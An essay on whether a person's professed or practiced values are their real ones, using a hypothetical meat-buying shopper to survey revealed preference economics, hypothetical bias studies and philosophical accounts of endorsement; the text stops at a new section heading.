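# Professed and Practiced Values: Which Are a Person's Real Values, and Can They Be Combined?

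## What exactly is in conflict when people say one thing and do another?

A person's professed values are the things they sincerely say matter to them. Their practiced values are the things their pattern of choices favors. The two often differ, and scholars disagree about which, if either, shows what the person really values. Economists have mostly trusted choices, while many philosophers give more weight to what a person approves of after thinking it over. The disagreement matters to anyone who acts on another person's behalf, such as a doctor, a policymaker or a friend, because relying on what the person says can lead to the opposite decision from relying on what they do.

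Suppose Maya sincerely says that animal suffering matters greatly and that nobody should buy factory-farmed meat. Yet every week she buys the cheapest chicken in the shop, which comes from a factory farm.

Many real people resemble Maya. *Perception and Awareness of Animal Welfare Among Residents of Malta* describes shoppers who hold strong beliefs about animal welfare but do not buy accordingly, a pattern researchers call the citizen-consumer disconnect. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) asked ethicists, other philosophers and academics in other fields to rate "regularly eating the meat of mammals" on a nine-point moral scale, and later asked whether they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal. Of those who rated the practice as bad, 27% had eaten it, compared with 47% of those who rated it neutral or good. The 27% is only a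 rough measure of how many people acted against their professed values, because eating one steak does not contradict a belief that *regular* meat-eating is bad, and the question excluded chicken. Some respondents also seem to have understated how often they ate meat. Of those who claimed one meat meal a week, 21% had eaten meat the evening before, when the figure should have been 14% at most.

### The words for what people value

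We identify a person's practiced values by looking at a series of their choices. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford imagines a man who talks at length about his love of classical music but whose Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in a year. His professed value is classical music, and his practiced value is pop. Economists similarly distinguish stated preferences, which are rankings of options based on what a person says they would choose or want, from revealed preferences, which are rankings inferred from what the person chooses.

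An endorsed value is something a person approves of on reflection, whether or not they say so or act on it. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) introduces the idea with the standard example, Harry Frankfurt's unwilling drug addict, who wants the drug but rejects that desire. The addict may never have told anyone, so he can endorse sobriety without professing it. People can also profess values they don't endorse. A man might sincerely repeat his father's line that everyone should own a house, then realize when he thinks about it that he doesn't care. This reflection relies on the knowledge and reasoning ability the person already has, whereas an idealized preference is what the person would prefer with full information and no errors of reasoning.

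An aspirational value is a professed value that a person is trying to live by but does not yet. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, retells Callard's example of a music student who wants to appreciate music for its own sake but does not yet do so. She promises herself chocolate for sitting through a symphony, a reward a music lover would not need.

To value something is to hold that it matters, which is different from merely wanting it. In Zhang's *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, Peta wants to eat an ice cream sandwich because her friends have bet that she will. Without the bet, she would rarely get one. Winning matters to her, but ice cream sandwiches don't matter to her much.

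Valuing something is also different from judging it good. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) writes that she believes opera is valuable but is not much moved by it. Her friends would be mystified if she paid a great deal to travel to the Wagner festival at Bayreuth, though the same trip would make sense for her mother, who values opera. The reverse may also happen. In *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, Kubala (2017) describes Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of time but gets caught up in a football tournament while living in Munich, and is soon following the players and grieving over defeats. He feels no shame about this and still denies that football is worthwhile. Kubala concludes that Rafael values football without believing it valuable.

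Kubala is arguing against the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something requires four elements: a belief that it is good, a susceptibility to emotions about it, a disposition to feel those emotions as fitting, and a disposition to treat facts about it as reasons when deciding what to do. (A disposition is a tendency to act, feel or think in a certain way under certain conditions.) Maya clearly has the belief, and she may have the emotions, if footage from a slaughterhouse upsets her. But the reasons have little visible effect on what she does at the meat counter.

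The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Desiring, Valuing, and Believing Good* (2012) that philosophers have greatly overstated the differences between wanting something, valuing it and believing it good, because roughly the same dispositions make all three true of a person. But he allows that these attitudes sometimes partly diverge, and one would expect to see this in people like Maya.

### Six ways for words and deeds to part

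Six different Mayas could say the same words and pay for the same chicken.

One of them does not care about animals and lies about it to keep the peace with a vegan housemate. A professed value has to be sincere, so she has none here, and her shopping fits what she privately thinks. Lip service is similar to lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) describes the moral philosopher R. M. Hare's observation that people sometimes say "I ought" and mean only that respectable people would say so. They are then reporting other people's values without adding their own.

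In another version of the example, Maya is mistaken about how the bird lived. The packet shows a green meadow, and she thinks the bird lived in one. Her purchase follows from her professed value and this false belief. Stafford gives a similar example about used cars, adapted from the economist George Akerlof. A buyer would pay $14,000 for a sound car and $10,000 for one with hidden defects, but she cannot tell them apart. Owners of sound cars will not sell for less than $14,000, and she will not risk offering that much for a car that may be defective, so she buys a defective one, which she does not want.

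A third Maya knows how the bird lived and cannot afford anything better. Stafford tells of an economist whose friend stops at a showroom and says he would like a sports car. "No you wouldn't," the economist replies, because otherwise he would have bought one. Everyone else understands that the friend would like one if he had the money. But Maya still has a choice if she could live on cheap lentils or beans, so poverty excuses her only if she can't, perhaps because of a medical diet.

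There is no puzzle about what Maya values if her words and purchases differ because she is lying, doesn't know how the chicken was raised, or can't afford anything else. If she is lying, she never held the value. If she lacks information or money, she may care about animals exactly as she says, and buying the chicken is evidence neither for nor against that. To find out, one would tell her how the farm works if she didn't know, or give her a raise if she was short of money, and see what she buys next.

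Suppose that Maya is sincere, knows about the farm, has the money, and buys the chicken anyway. She may be weak-willed, meaning that she acts against her own judgment of what is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from ordinary trade-offs. It is puzzling when Joseph does one thing while convinced that another would be better all things considered, but not when Jimmy picks the less healthy dessert, since he presumably thinks it the better dessert overall. If Maya held that animals matter a great deal but her children's school trip matters more, she would be like Jimmy, and there would be no conflict to explain. But she has said that *nobody* should buy this meat, which is a judgment about what is best overall.

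Hare thought that a person who can do what he says he ought to do, but does something else, does not genuinely judge that he ought to do it. J. L. Austin's example of his own weakness for ice cream challenges this view. He could take a second portion at a college dinner, perhaps against his principles, calmly and without losing control of himself. Austin seems right about the ice cream, but Maya's case is harder because she lapses every week, so her behavior starts to look like a policy.

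Maya may instead be deceiving herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a minimal definition of a self-deceiver as someone who, because of some motive or emotion, acquires and keeps a seemingly false belief despite evidence to the contrary, and who may behave as if partly aware of the truth. One of its examples is Josh, who loves a certain chocolate. He would be happier wrongly believing that no exploited farmers produced it than wrongly believing that they did. Maya might assure herself that this farm is better than most, and change the channel when the documentary comes on. She would be sincere, unlike a liar, but would have a motive for staying wrong that she wouldn't have if she were simply ignorant.

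Maya's evasions are hard to interpret. She would have little reason to avoid the truth if animals meant nothing to her, yet by avoiding it she never has to give anything up for them. A worse possibility is that her false belief is about herself. She may believe that she cares about animals because she would like to be that sort of person, and then even what she sincerely says is poor evidence of what she values.

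Finally, Maya may be trying to change but not have succeeded yet. Callard's work suggests two versions of this. In one, Maya already values the welfare of animals and is working to bring her habits into line. In the other, she has only concluded that she *ought* to value it, and is trying to learn to care. Callard points out that reaching this conclusion changes a person's judgment about what to value but does not amount to adopting the value. Katsafanas doubts that this kind of striving requires Callard's special theory of reasons, but he agrees that people do it and gives his own slow conversion to running as an example. In either version Maya might buy tofu and let it spoil, so an observer could not tell the two apart. Waiting for the inner struggle to end may not help, because, as Buttlar and Pauer (2026) point out in *Disentangling the meat paradox*, conflict over meat can outlast a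 successful change of diet.

In weakness of will, self-deception and unfinished change, a fact about prices or labels does not remove the conflict, because both sides of it belong to Maya. Real shoppers' conflicts probably combine several kinds. The Maltese study lists trouble processing information, cost, leaving the responsibility to others, and a "willed blindness" to what meat production does. The ethicists in Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey are a purer sample, since they presumably know where beef comes from and can afford alternatives. Among those who rated meat-eating as bad, the share who had eaten meat at their last evening meal was again 27%.

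### Three questions about Maya

People who argue about what Maya "really" values are often answering different questions. A supermarket manager wants to know what she will buy. Her past receipts are the obvious guide to that, although what she says helps somewhat too, as the gap between 27% and 47% in the survey indicates. But her receipts might be a bad guide to how she would vote on a ban on cages.

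Two people can agree on every prediction about what Maya will do and still disagree about what she values. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, imagine Barak, a devoted partner who sinks into a severe depression. He stops making any effort with his partner Abby, hardly reacts to her good or bad news, and gives her needs no special weight. When asked, he sincerely says that he values the partnership. Nobody expects much of him this month, but philosophers who identify valuing with a set of dispositions will say that he no longer values the partnership, while those who identify it with an underlying mental state can say that he does. Jahn and Beck suspect that the choice between these views depends partly on what people want to use the concept of valuing for, such as explaining behavior by its mental causes or dealing with one another. If so, an interest in predicting what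 Maya will do can influence an answer that was supposed to be about her values.

Another question is what other people should respect or promote on her behalf. Suppose her housemate does the shopping with her money and she has left no list. He might be certain that she cares more about price than about chickens, and still think he owes it to her to go by what she has said. Or he might be sure that she cares about chickens and still think it is not his place to reform her diet. Respecting a person can also differ greatly from acting on a prediction of what they will do. Everyone expects the unwilling addict to take the drug, but that alone gives nobody a reason to hand it to him.

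### Not knowing, and there being nothing to know

Suppose someone has collected all of Maya's receipts and conversations and still cannot tell what she values. This could be underdetermination, in which the evidence fits several answers, although one of them may be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The shopper cannot have bought six oranges, but may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. The total is not enough to tell which, but looking in the bag would settle it.

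It could also be indeterminacy, in which no fact makes one answer true rather than another. Jahn and Beck give the example of a teacher who readily asserts that girls and boys can be equally good at math, but consistently overrates the boys and underrates the girls. Schwitzgebel thinks there is no clear yes or no to whether someone like her believes what she asserts. She has some of the dispositions that go with the belief and lacks others, and on his view there is no further fact to find once those are listed. According to Jahn and Beck, his opponents Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum would reply that she has two definite beliefs, one that governs what she says and another that governs what she does. Anyone who claims indeterminacy about Maya has to rule out a similar reply.

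An incomplete ranking leaves some pairs of options uncompared, which is different from ranking them equal. If Maya ranked the cheap chicken and the humane one exactly equal, a penny off either should make her choose it, but if she has never ranked them against each other, a penny off may not be enough to decide.

That leaves four answers to test. The first is that deeds count, so Maya values a cheap dinner above the welfare of chickens, whatever she says. The second is that endorsement counts. If she stands by her view of animals on reflection, that is what she values, and she fails to live up to it when she shops. Her words matter here only as evidence of what she endorses, which is why merely professing a value is not treated as a separate answer. The third, the skeptic's, is that in cases like hers there is no fact about which value is the real one. The fourth is that both count, and Maya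 values the animals and the cheap dinner, perhaps in different ways. This answer has the advantage of recognizing both what she endorses and what she does, but it does not yet tell her housemate which chicken to buy.

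## Do a person's actions show what they value?

The view that actions show what a person values has its most exact form in economics. In the 1930s, economists explained what people bought by their preferences, which nobody could observe. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed doing without preferences. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), he wanted to derive the laws of consumer demand from conditions on choices alone, because choices can be observed.

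His main condition was that choices be consistent, so that a person who chooses x when y is available never chooses y when x is available. Suppose Maya's shop sells factory-farmed chicken, free-range chicken and tofu, and she buys the factory-farmed chicken. The next week, the tofu has sold out and nothing else has changed. If she now buys the free-range chicken, she breaks the condition, because she has chosen each chicken when she could have had the other. If she buys the factory-farmed chicken again, she meets the condition, and an economist will say she has revealed a preference for factory-farmed over free-range chicken.

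The condition still allows choices that fit no ranking from best to worst. Suppose Maya only ever sees two of the products at a time. She picks factory-farmed chicken over free-range, free-range over tofu, and tofu over factory-farmed. She has not broken the condition, because no pair comes up twice. If the shop then offered her all three, any purchase would break it, because she had earlier rejected each product in favor of one of the others. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger condition that rules out such circular choices, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a numerical scale of preference from a finite list of purchases. Samuelson had set out to get rid of preferences, but economists now use such scales to estimate them and predict what people will choose in new situations.

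Several philosophers have recently defended the claim that a preference is nothing more than a pattern of choices. This is bolder than saying that economists should look only at choices when they want to learn someone's preferences. But the philosophers apply their claim only to the word "preference" as economists use it at work. Beck notes that an economist who accepts it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her state of mind. So even if these philosophers are right, we can't yet conclude anything about what Maya *values*.

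R. M. Hare opened *The Language of Morals* (1952) by saying that the surest way to find out a person's moral principles is to study what he does. Hare thought that people may profess principles in conversation that they ignore in practice, and that they show which ones they really hold when they must choose between courses of action, knowing all the relevant facts. If Maya believes in the green meadow on the packet, she lacks some of those facts, so by Hare's test her purchases alone don't show which principles she holds.

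In *Far Thoughts Fit Ideals*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson says that to an economist a person's values are "just whatever preferences explain his behavior." He calls the abstract goals that people proudly embrace in words "ideals." He is commenting on a psychology study in which some volunteers were prompted to think abstractly, others were prompted to think concretely, and a third group got no prompt. The abstract thinkers were more inclined to follow their professed values, for example by saying they would go out of their way to recycle a phone battery. The unprompted group answered like the concrete thinkers. Hanson infers that concrete thinking is our normal mode, and suggests that abstract thinking is designed more for talking than for doing.

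That last step is speculative, and saying that one would recycle a battery is only a claim. The older studies that Hanson quotes are also less one-sided than he implies. In one, the professed values of theology students on their way to give a talk did not predict whether they would help someone. In another, values failed to predict what people intended to do in about a quarter of the imagined situations, which suggests that values did predict it in most of the others. Hanson leaves open whether, and in what sense, people who ignore their ideals are mistaken about what they want. Even if Maya's housemate agrees to call her concern for animals an ideal, he still has to decide whether to act on it.

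### How far words and deeds come apart

The main reason to distrust what people say they value is that they can say it without giving anything up. Economists began to study this closely after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, when lawyers had to put a price on cleaning up the Alaskan coast. Clean coasts aren't sold, so the obvious method was to ask people what they would pay for one. The difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay is called hypothetical bias.

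*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes several ways to learn what someone would really pay for a product. One is a lottery in which the buyer names a price and the seller draws another at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the named one, the buyer must buy at the drawn price. Otherwise there is no sale. Suppose a free-range chicken is worth £8 to Maya. If she names £10, she may have to pay £9 for it, and if she names £6, she may miss the chance to buy it for £7. She therefore does best to name £8.

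Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, combined 131 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they actually paid. On average, people said they would pay about twice what they did, according to Crane's *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (2018). *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which uses 462 observations from 87 studies, also finds a factor of two. But Schmidt and Bijmolt looked at 77 studies of consumer goods only and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average, and by more for expensive and specialist products. The difference is probably due in part to the kinds of goods studied. The larger estimates include donations and public goods such as a clean coast, where people have less practice at paying and more reason to want to look generous.

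These averages show that people exaggerate how much they would give up, not that they don't care. Suppose Maya tells a researcher that she would pay £4 extra for a free-range chicken. If she is overstating by a factor of two, she would really pay £2 extra, and if she is overstating by 21%, she would pay about £3.30. In a shop that charges £3 extra, she would buy the chicken in the second case but not in the first. In both cases, she cares enough about how the bird lived to pay something extra.

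Simple prompts can also reduce exaggeration. In Penn and Hu's data, warning people that respondents tend to overstate reduced the gap by 41%, stressing that honest answers were important reduced it by 95%, and asking people how certain they were of their answers reduced it by 99%. Other evidence on warnings is weaker. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, examined twelve studies that had tested a warning and published its wording, and found that it clearly worked in only three. Still, if what people say about their values were just noise, asking how sure they are should not reduce the gap nearly so much.

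A much bigger gap appears when people choose between money and someone else's pain. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 volunteers £20 each and had each of them make 20 decisions. In each decision, paying £1 spared a stranger an electric shock, paying less weakened the shock, and paying nothing left it at full strength. Volunteers could keep whatever money they had left, and a random draw could multiply it by up to ten. They had met the stranger and felt a mild shock themselves, and they watched what they believed was live video of the stranger's hand. The video was a recording, and the stranger worked for the experimenters. Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do.

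The readers said they would keep £1.53 on average, while the volunteers with real money kept £12.52. Every volunteer with real money kept some of it, but only 7% of the readers said they would. The researchers also surveyed 88 other people, 74% of whom had predicted the opposite, that real stakes would make people kinder.

FeldmanHall and colleagues attribute much of this to the influence of real money, but their follow-up makes that explanation doubtful. Fifteen new volunteers met the stranger, felt the sample shock and made all twenty decisions, knowing that both the money and the shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as the people playing for real. The brevity of the short description, rather than the lack of real money, therefore seems to have misled its readers. However, fifteen people are too few to rule out a modest difference, and people who know that nobody will be hurt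 may feel free to keep as much of the imaginary money as they can.

Two other features of the experiment matter for Maya. Different people took each version, so the experiment doesn't show anyone saying one thing and then doing another. The volunteers with real money gave up £7.48 on average, more than a third of what they had, to spare a stranger pain. Judged by their actions, they cared about the stranger a fair amount, though less than the readers imagined they would.

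I have found no close repetition of this experiment among the later work, but related studies point the same way.

 

*Why (Field) Experiments on Unethical Behavior Are Important* compares what people said in a survey with what they did in the same situation more than a year later. Its abstract reports a strong discrepancy, although some people may have changed their minds in the meantime. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* is about judgments of what someone *should* do. In a real game show, more people thought a player should press a button than thought an audience member should. Answers about an imaginary runaway train had leaned the same way, but answers about an imaginary version of the game show had leaned the other way. So making an imagined case more realistic does not reliably bring people's answers closer to what they would think or do in real life.

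The survey of professors about meat is closer to Maya's situation, and *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) breaks down its results by field. In the survey, 60% of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the non-philosophers. Ethicists and non-philosophers therefore differed by 41 points in opinion but by only 8 points in what they had eaten, and the 8-point difference could be due to chance. Schwitzgebel and Rust also pooled 17 measures of conduct, from returning library books to answering students' emails, and found that ethicists fell short of the norm 30.1% of the time and non-ethicists 31.0%.

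Later surveys make diet look like an exception. Hou, Ding and Yu (2022), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the study in mainland China and again found little difference between ethicists and others on most issues. But the ethicists were stricter about eating meat, and they reported eating in line with their views. An earlier repetition in German-speaking countries also found that ethicists disapproved more of eating meat and reported eating less of it. However, only about 8% of the Chinese professors replied, and all these diet figures are self-reported.

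People's reports of their own conduct are also talk. In the American survey, 66% of ethicists but only 42% of other philosophers said they had given at least 3% of their income to charity. Schwitzgebel and Rust had promised half the people they contacted that each reply would earn $10 for a charity of the respondent's choice. The promise detectably raised the response rate only among the other philosophers, from 59% to 67%. The effect was barely statistically significant, but it doesn't confirm that the ethicists were more generous.

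### What a purchase leaves open

Hausman (2023) shows in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the person believes. In his example, borrowed from Francesco Guala, Tony and Vincent both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, but Tony would rather eat at Pizza Vesuvio, which he wrongly believes is closed. Similarly, Maya might buy the cheap chicken because she thinks that "free-range" is a marketing trick and those birds live no better, or that one shopper has no effect on how many birds a farm raises. Either belief could explain her purchase even if she cares about chickens as much as she says.

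The easiest way to learn what Maya believes about labels is to ask her. But as Hausman points out, saying "I believe that" is evidence of a belief only if the speaker means to tell the truth, and that is an assumption about what the speaker wants. An observer who takes Maya's word about the label therefore needs a reason to trust her less about her values. A fair reason is that people get more credit for caring about animals than for having opinions about packaging. That justifies discounting what she says about her values, but hardly ignoring it.

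People also have preferences about things they never get to choose. Voters want one candidate to win, although no single voter decides the election. Maya may greatly prefer a world without factory farms, but she can't bring it about by shopping. She can only pay more for a chicken that lived better, while the farms carry on as before. If she declines, we learn little about how she ranks a world with factory farms against one without them.

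Amartya Sen raised a different difficulty in "Rational Fools" (1977). If other people's suffering upsets you, helping them also makes you feel better, and Sen calls this sympathy. Commitment can lead you to help because you think the suffering is wrong, even though you would be better off doing something else. Sen concluded that a person's choices need not follow what they would prefer for themselves. Suppose Maya has promised her housemate to keep the food bill under a certain limit. She buys the cheap chicken to keep her word, though she would much rather have bought the more expensive one. Her receipt looks the same as that of someone who has never thought about chickens' welfare.

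Hausman thinks economists can account for such cases by defining preference broadly, as a ranking of options by everything the person finds relevant to the choice, including moral commitments. By this definition, Maya did prefer the cheap chicken, given her promise. Her choice then matches her preference, but "she preferred it" becomes much less informative, because we can no longer tell from it whether she was moved by the price, the taste or the promise. Someone who asks what Maya values is trying to distinguish those motives.

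A person's choices can be a poor guide even to what is good for that person. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) identifies five conditions under which people's choices are likely to depart from their true interests. Most of its evidence comes from retirement saving, but each condition has a parallel in buying meat.

One is passive choice, in which people accept whatever happens if they do nothing. At four companies where new employees had to sign up for a savings plan, between 25% and 43% had joined by six months after starting work. When the companies enrolled everyone automatically and let them opt out, the figure was between 86% and 96%. The employees' values are unlikely to have changed that much. If the shop filled in Maya's standing online grocery order for her, the weekly chicken may show little more than that she has never edited the list.

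Complexity also distorts choices. For every ten extra funds a savings plan offered, the share of employees who joined was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower, and two firms raised enrollment by 10 to 22 points by offering a single ready-made option. A shopper facing six welfare labels may likewise give up and buy the cheapest packet.

Limited personal experience is a problem because people learn mostly from what happens to them. Borrowers learn to pay on time by paying late fees. But when Enron and two other companies collapsed and wiped out savings their employees held in company stock, workers elsewhere did little to reduce their holdings in their own employers' stock. Maya gets even less feedback, since she can't tell from her dinner how the chicken lived.

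Third-party marketing affects choices too. Funds that track the same stock index charge fees that differ by a factor of about ten. Better service does not explain the difference, which Beshears and colleagues attribute partly to branding. The meadow on Maya's packet can influence her in a similar way, even if she half knows that it is only a picture.

The last condition, choice over time, is the most damaging to the idea that actions settle what a person values, because it can make a person's actions conflict. Beshears and colleagues describe a person for whom anything in the future counts half as much as it would now. Suppose that paying for the free-range chicken causes Maya 4 units of discomfort at the till and brings her 6 units of satisfaction the next day. A week ahead, both are in the future, so she counts them as 2 and 3. The balance is +1, and she plans to buy it. At the till, the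 discomfort counts in full while the satisfaction still counts half, so the balance is 3 − 4 = −1, and she buys the other chicken.

The same thing happens whenever the satisfaction is worth between 4 and 8 units. If it is worth less than 4, she never plans to buy the free-range chicken, and if it is worth more than 8, she buys it even at the till. In between, she would buy the free-range chicken if the shop made her order a week in advance and the factory-farmed one if she chose on the spot, so her purchases would reveal opposite preferences depending on when she had to choose.

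Some of this may not apply to an ordinary shopper. Buying chicken is far simpler than choosing a pension, and Maya does it every week, so she has had many chances to correct a mistake. If she shops in person, reads the labels and still buys the cheap chicken for years, passivity and confusion become poor explanations, though lack of feedback and immediate temptation could still play a part. Beshears and colleagues are also concerned with people's own interests, whereas Maya's professed value concerns the interests of chickens, and a choice could serve her interests while going against theirs.

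Choices also depend on what is available. If Maya's shop stocks only one kind of chicken, we cannot tell from her receipts which kind she would choose if it stocked others. For this reason, Hawkins (2025), in *Stating the revealed preferences of choice*, objects to treating choices as a "gold standard" for evidence of what people prefer. In many North American cities, most of the available homes are detached houses, so living in one is weak evidence that a person likes that kind of home best. Hawkins accepts that people can say what they like in a survey, and thinks planners need evidence from both surveys and choices.

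### Choices Maya would make

Those who think actions show what a person values have a good reply to much of this, which is to look at more actions. One purchase proves little, but an observer could ask what Maya buys when the free-range chicken costs only 10p more, when she has just had a pay raise, when she trusts the label, or when she orders a week ahead. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, whose view both Hausman and Beck discuss, holds that when economists ascribe a preference for one option over another, they mean only that the person does or would choose it from some specified set of options, so choices the person never actually faces count too.

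Thoma's example is a woman who drinks coffee one day and tea the next. She seems inconsistent until we learn that she had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm. We can resolve this by describing her options more finely, as coffee on a quiet day and tea before a meeting. Similarly, "free-range chicken that she believes is a fraud" is a different option from "free-range chicken that she trusts," and Maya may reject the first and buy the second.

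This deals with false beliefs, lack of money, bad labels and standing orders, since in each case we can ask what Maya would do without the obstacle. It also helps us estimate how strongly she holds a value, not only whether she holds it. If she switches to free-range when the price difference falls below £1, she places some value on the bird's welfare, and we have a rough idea how much. If she would not switch even at the same price, her professed concern seems very weak. Asking what she would do in these cases seems a better test of her sincerity than counting how often she has made the same purchase.

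Using hypothetical choices gives up much of what made choices attractive as evidence. Samuelson wanted to rely on what anyone can observe, and nobody can observe a choice that a person never makes. Hausman argues that a claim about a hypothetical choice is really a prediction, made true by the person's present disposition to choose one thing if they came to believe it was available. He thinks a disposition that depends on belief in this way is just a preference in the ordinary, mental sense.

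Beck finds the same difficulty in Thoma's finer descriptions. They treat coffee before a meeting and coffee on a quiet day as different options, but presumably not coffee in a blue cup and coffee in a white one. Thoma's rule is to include a feature whenever the person's choice depends on whether they believe it is present. Beck replies that such features make a difference because the person's motives respond to them, so anyone who follows the rule is already collecting information about motives, even if they don't call it that.

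Beck also doubts that a pattern of choices can explain the choices in it. If someone jogged Maya's arm so that her hand landed on the free-range chicken, we would not expect her to buy anything different next week. Her purchases resemble one another because something in her produces them all, and changing one purchase does not change that source. *Causal explanation and revealed preferences* defends explanations by behavior in some cases, such as when many different states of mind would lead to the same behavior, or when a person's surroundings are a large part of its cause. Such explanations may suit what thousands of shoppers do when a store moves its cheapest meat to eye level. They are less help with Maya, because the more her surroundings explain a purchase, the less we can learn about her from it.

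Relying on actions is also difficult in practice. A supermarket can vary its prices and watch what happens, but in most of the other situations the only practical method is to ask Maya what she would do. That means relying again on her words, which her actions were supposed to replace. Her answer is a stated preference, subject to the exaggeration that the surveys found, though detailed questions may help, as they seem to have done in the experiment with the shocks.

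The wider the range of situations, the less likely Maya's choices are to all suggest the same values. She might buy the cheap chicken at the till, order the free-range one a week ahead, vote to ban cages, and spend an evening persuading a friend to give up meat. These are all actions, and some take time or money. Even a complete record of them would fit more than one combination of values and mistakes. An observer who treats the purchase at the till as showing what she values, and the advance order and the vote as lapses, needs a reason beyond the choices themselves.

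## Do the values a person endorses on reflection count as the real ones?

If Maya orders free-range chicken a week ahead but buys factory-farmed chicken at the till, her choices alone don't show which was the lapse. She may think it over and conclude that the advance order was right and the purchase at the till was a failure. Many philosophers would say this conclusion shows what she values. They then have to explain what endorsement is and why it should outrank a habit she has had for years.

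### Four accounts of endorsement

Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is for something like a chicken or a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. Frankfurt was mainly interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a certain desire to be the one that moves them to act. Watson's "Free Agency" (1975) explains the difference with Frankfurt's example of a man who wants to know what it is like to crave heroin but doesn't want to take any. The man has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

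The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to stay off the drug rather than his desire to take it, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton," an addict who may have the same two desires but does not care which one he acts on. *Frankfurt's Theory*, which restates the paper as numbered definitions, makes second-order volitions necessary for being a person.

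On Frankfurt's account, Maya sides with her concern for animals if she wants it to determine what she buys. If she feels both desires and doesn't mind which one she acts on, she has taken neither side, though she may buy the same things. Frankfurt was trying to explain free will. Sayre-McCord and Smith, in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, note that he later argued against using his idea to explain valuing, but other philosophers have used it that way.

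Watson ties valuing to thinking something good. He says a person's values are the principles and ends they would put forward, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as defining a good and defensible life. He calls these values the person's valuational system. Together with the person's factual beliefs, they lead to judgments about what to do, all things considered. He calls whatever moves the person to act their motivational system. The two systems overlap, but hunger, anger and upbringing can move people to do things they don't judge worth doing.

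The two systems can differ so completely that a person wants something he doesn't value at all. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, even though he sees no merit at all in injuring him. More often, people see some value in what they want, but want it more strongly than they value it. Watson compares a celibate who thinks sex worthwhile but prefers a life without it with a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil. Only the celibate believes he is giving something up. Maya is surely more like the celibate, since she thinks that saving £3 is worth something. Watson would therefore say that she values a cheap dinner, but less than the welfare of chickens, even though her desire for the dinner is stronger.

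If someone were never inclined to act on a supposed value, even in suitable circumstances, Watson would conclude that they did not hold it. Maya would probably fail this test if she would not choose the free-range chicken even at the same price. But she can pass it without buying that chicken in the shop, for instance by hesitating at the till or by ordering it in advance.

David Lewis thought that to value something is to desire to desire it. He defended this view in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989; Lewis's paper reprinted 1999). He first roughly defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, then asks what valuing is. Unlike Frankfurt, he does not require Maya to want her concern for animals to prevail over her competing desires. She values animals' welfare if she wants to want it.

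Lewis's account seems too broad. The man who is curious about heroin wants to want it, but he doesn't value it. Lewis could perhaps exclude desires that a person wants only as a means to something else, such as knowledge. Callard's attitude to opera is harder to exclude. If she wants to want to go to Bayreuth for the sake of the music, Lewis's account implies that she already values opera, even though it hardly moves her and she only aspires to value it.

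Michael Smith argued in "Valuing: Desiring or Believing?" (1992) that to value something is to believe that it is desirable, which for him means roughly that one would want it if one were fully rational. In the 1989 symposium he had argued that anyone who judges an action desirable is either motivated to do it or irrational. He drew on Michael Stocker, who pointed out that people who are tired, ill or in despair may see all the good they could do and lack the will to do it. Smith can therefore say that Barak, the depressed partner from earlier, still values his relationship. He can also say that Maya would still value buying the better chicken if she were too exhausted to feel any pull toward it, as long as she still believed that buying it was desirable.

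Smith also objects that desires to desire don't have enough structure. Maya might be certain that the welfare of chickens matters a little, or only half convinced that it matters enormously. A belief about value can capture both how sure she is and how much she thinks is at stake. A desire to desire also involves two strengths, the strength of the higher desire and the strength of the desire she wants to have. But nothing determines which of these should represent how sure she is and which should represent how much she thinks is at stake.

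Smith has since given up the view that belief is enough. He and Sayre-McCord now hold that a person values something when they desire it and believe that it is good. On this view, if Maya believed that chickens matter but had no desire for them to live better, she would not value their welfare.

If Maya is sincere, wishes she bought better chicken, and feels some pull toward doing so, all four philosophers' accounts imply that she values animal welfare. The philosophers disagree about less typical cases, such as one in which she has the belief without the desire. Rossi and colleagues object to all accounts that rely on desire, belief, care or a combination of them. They propose that to value something is to have a sentiment toward it, and that there are as many ways of valuing as there are types of sentiment. On this view, Maya's distress at slaughterhouse footage might be better evidence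 of what she values than her considered judgment of factory farms.

### Would she press the button?

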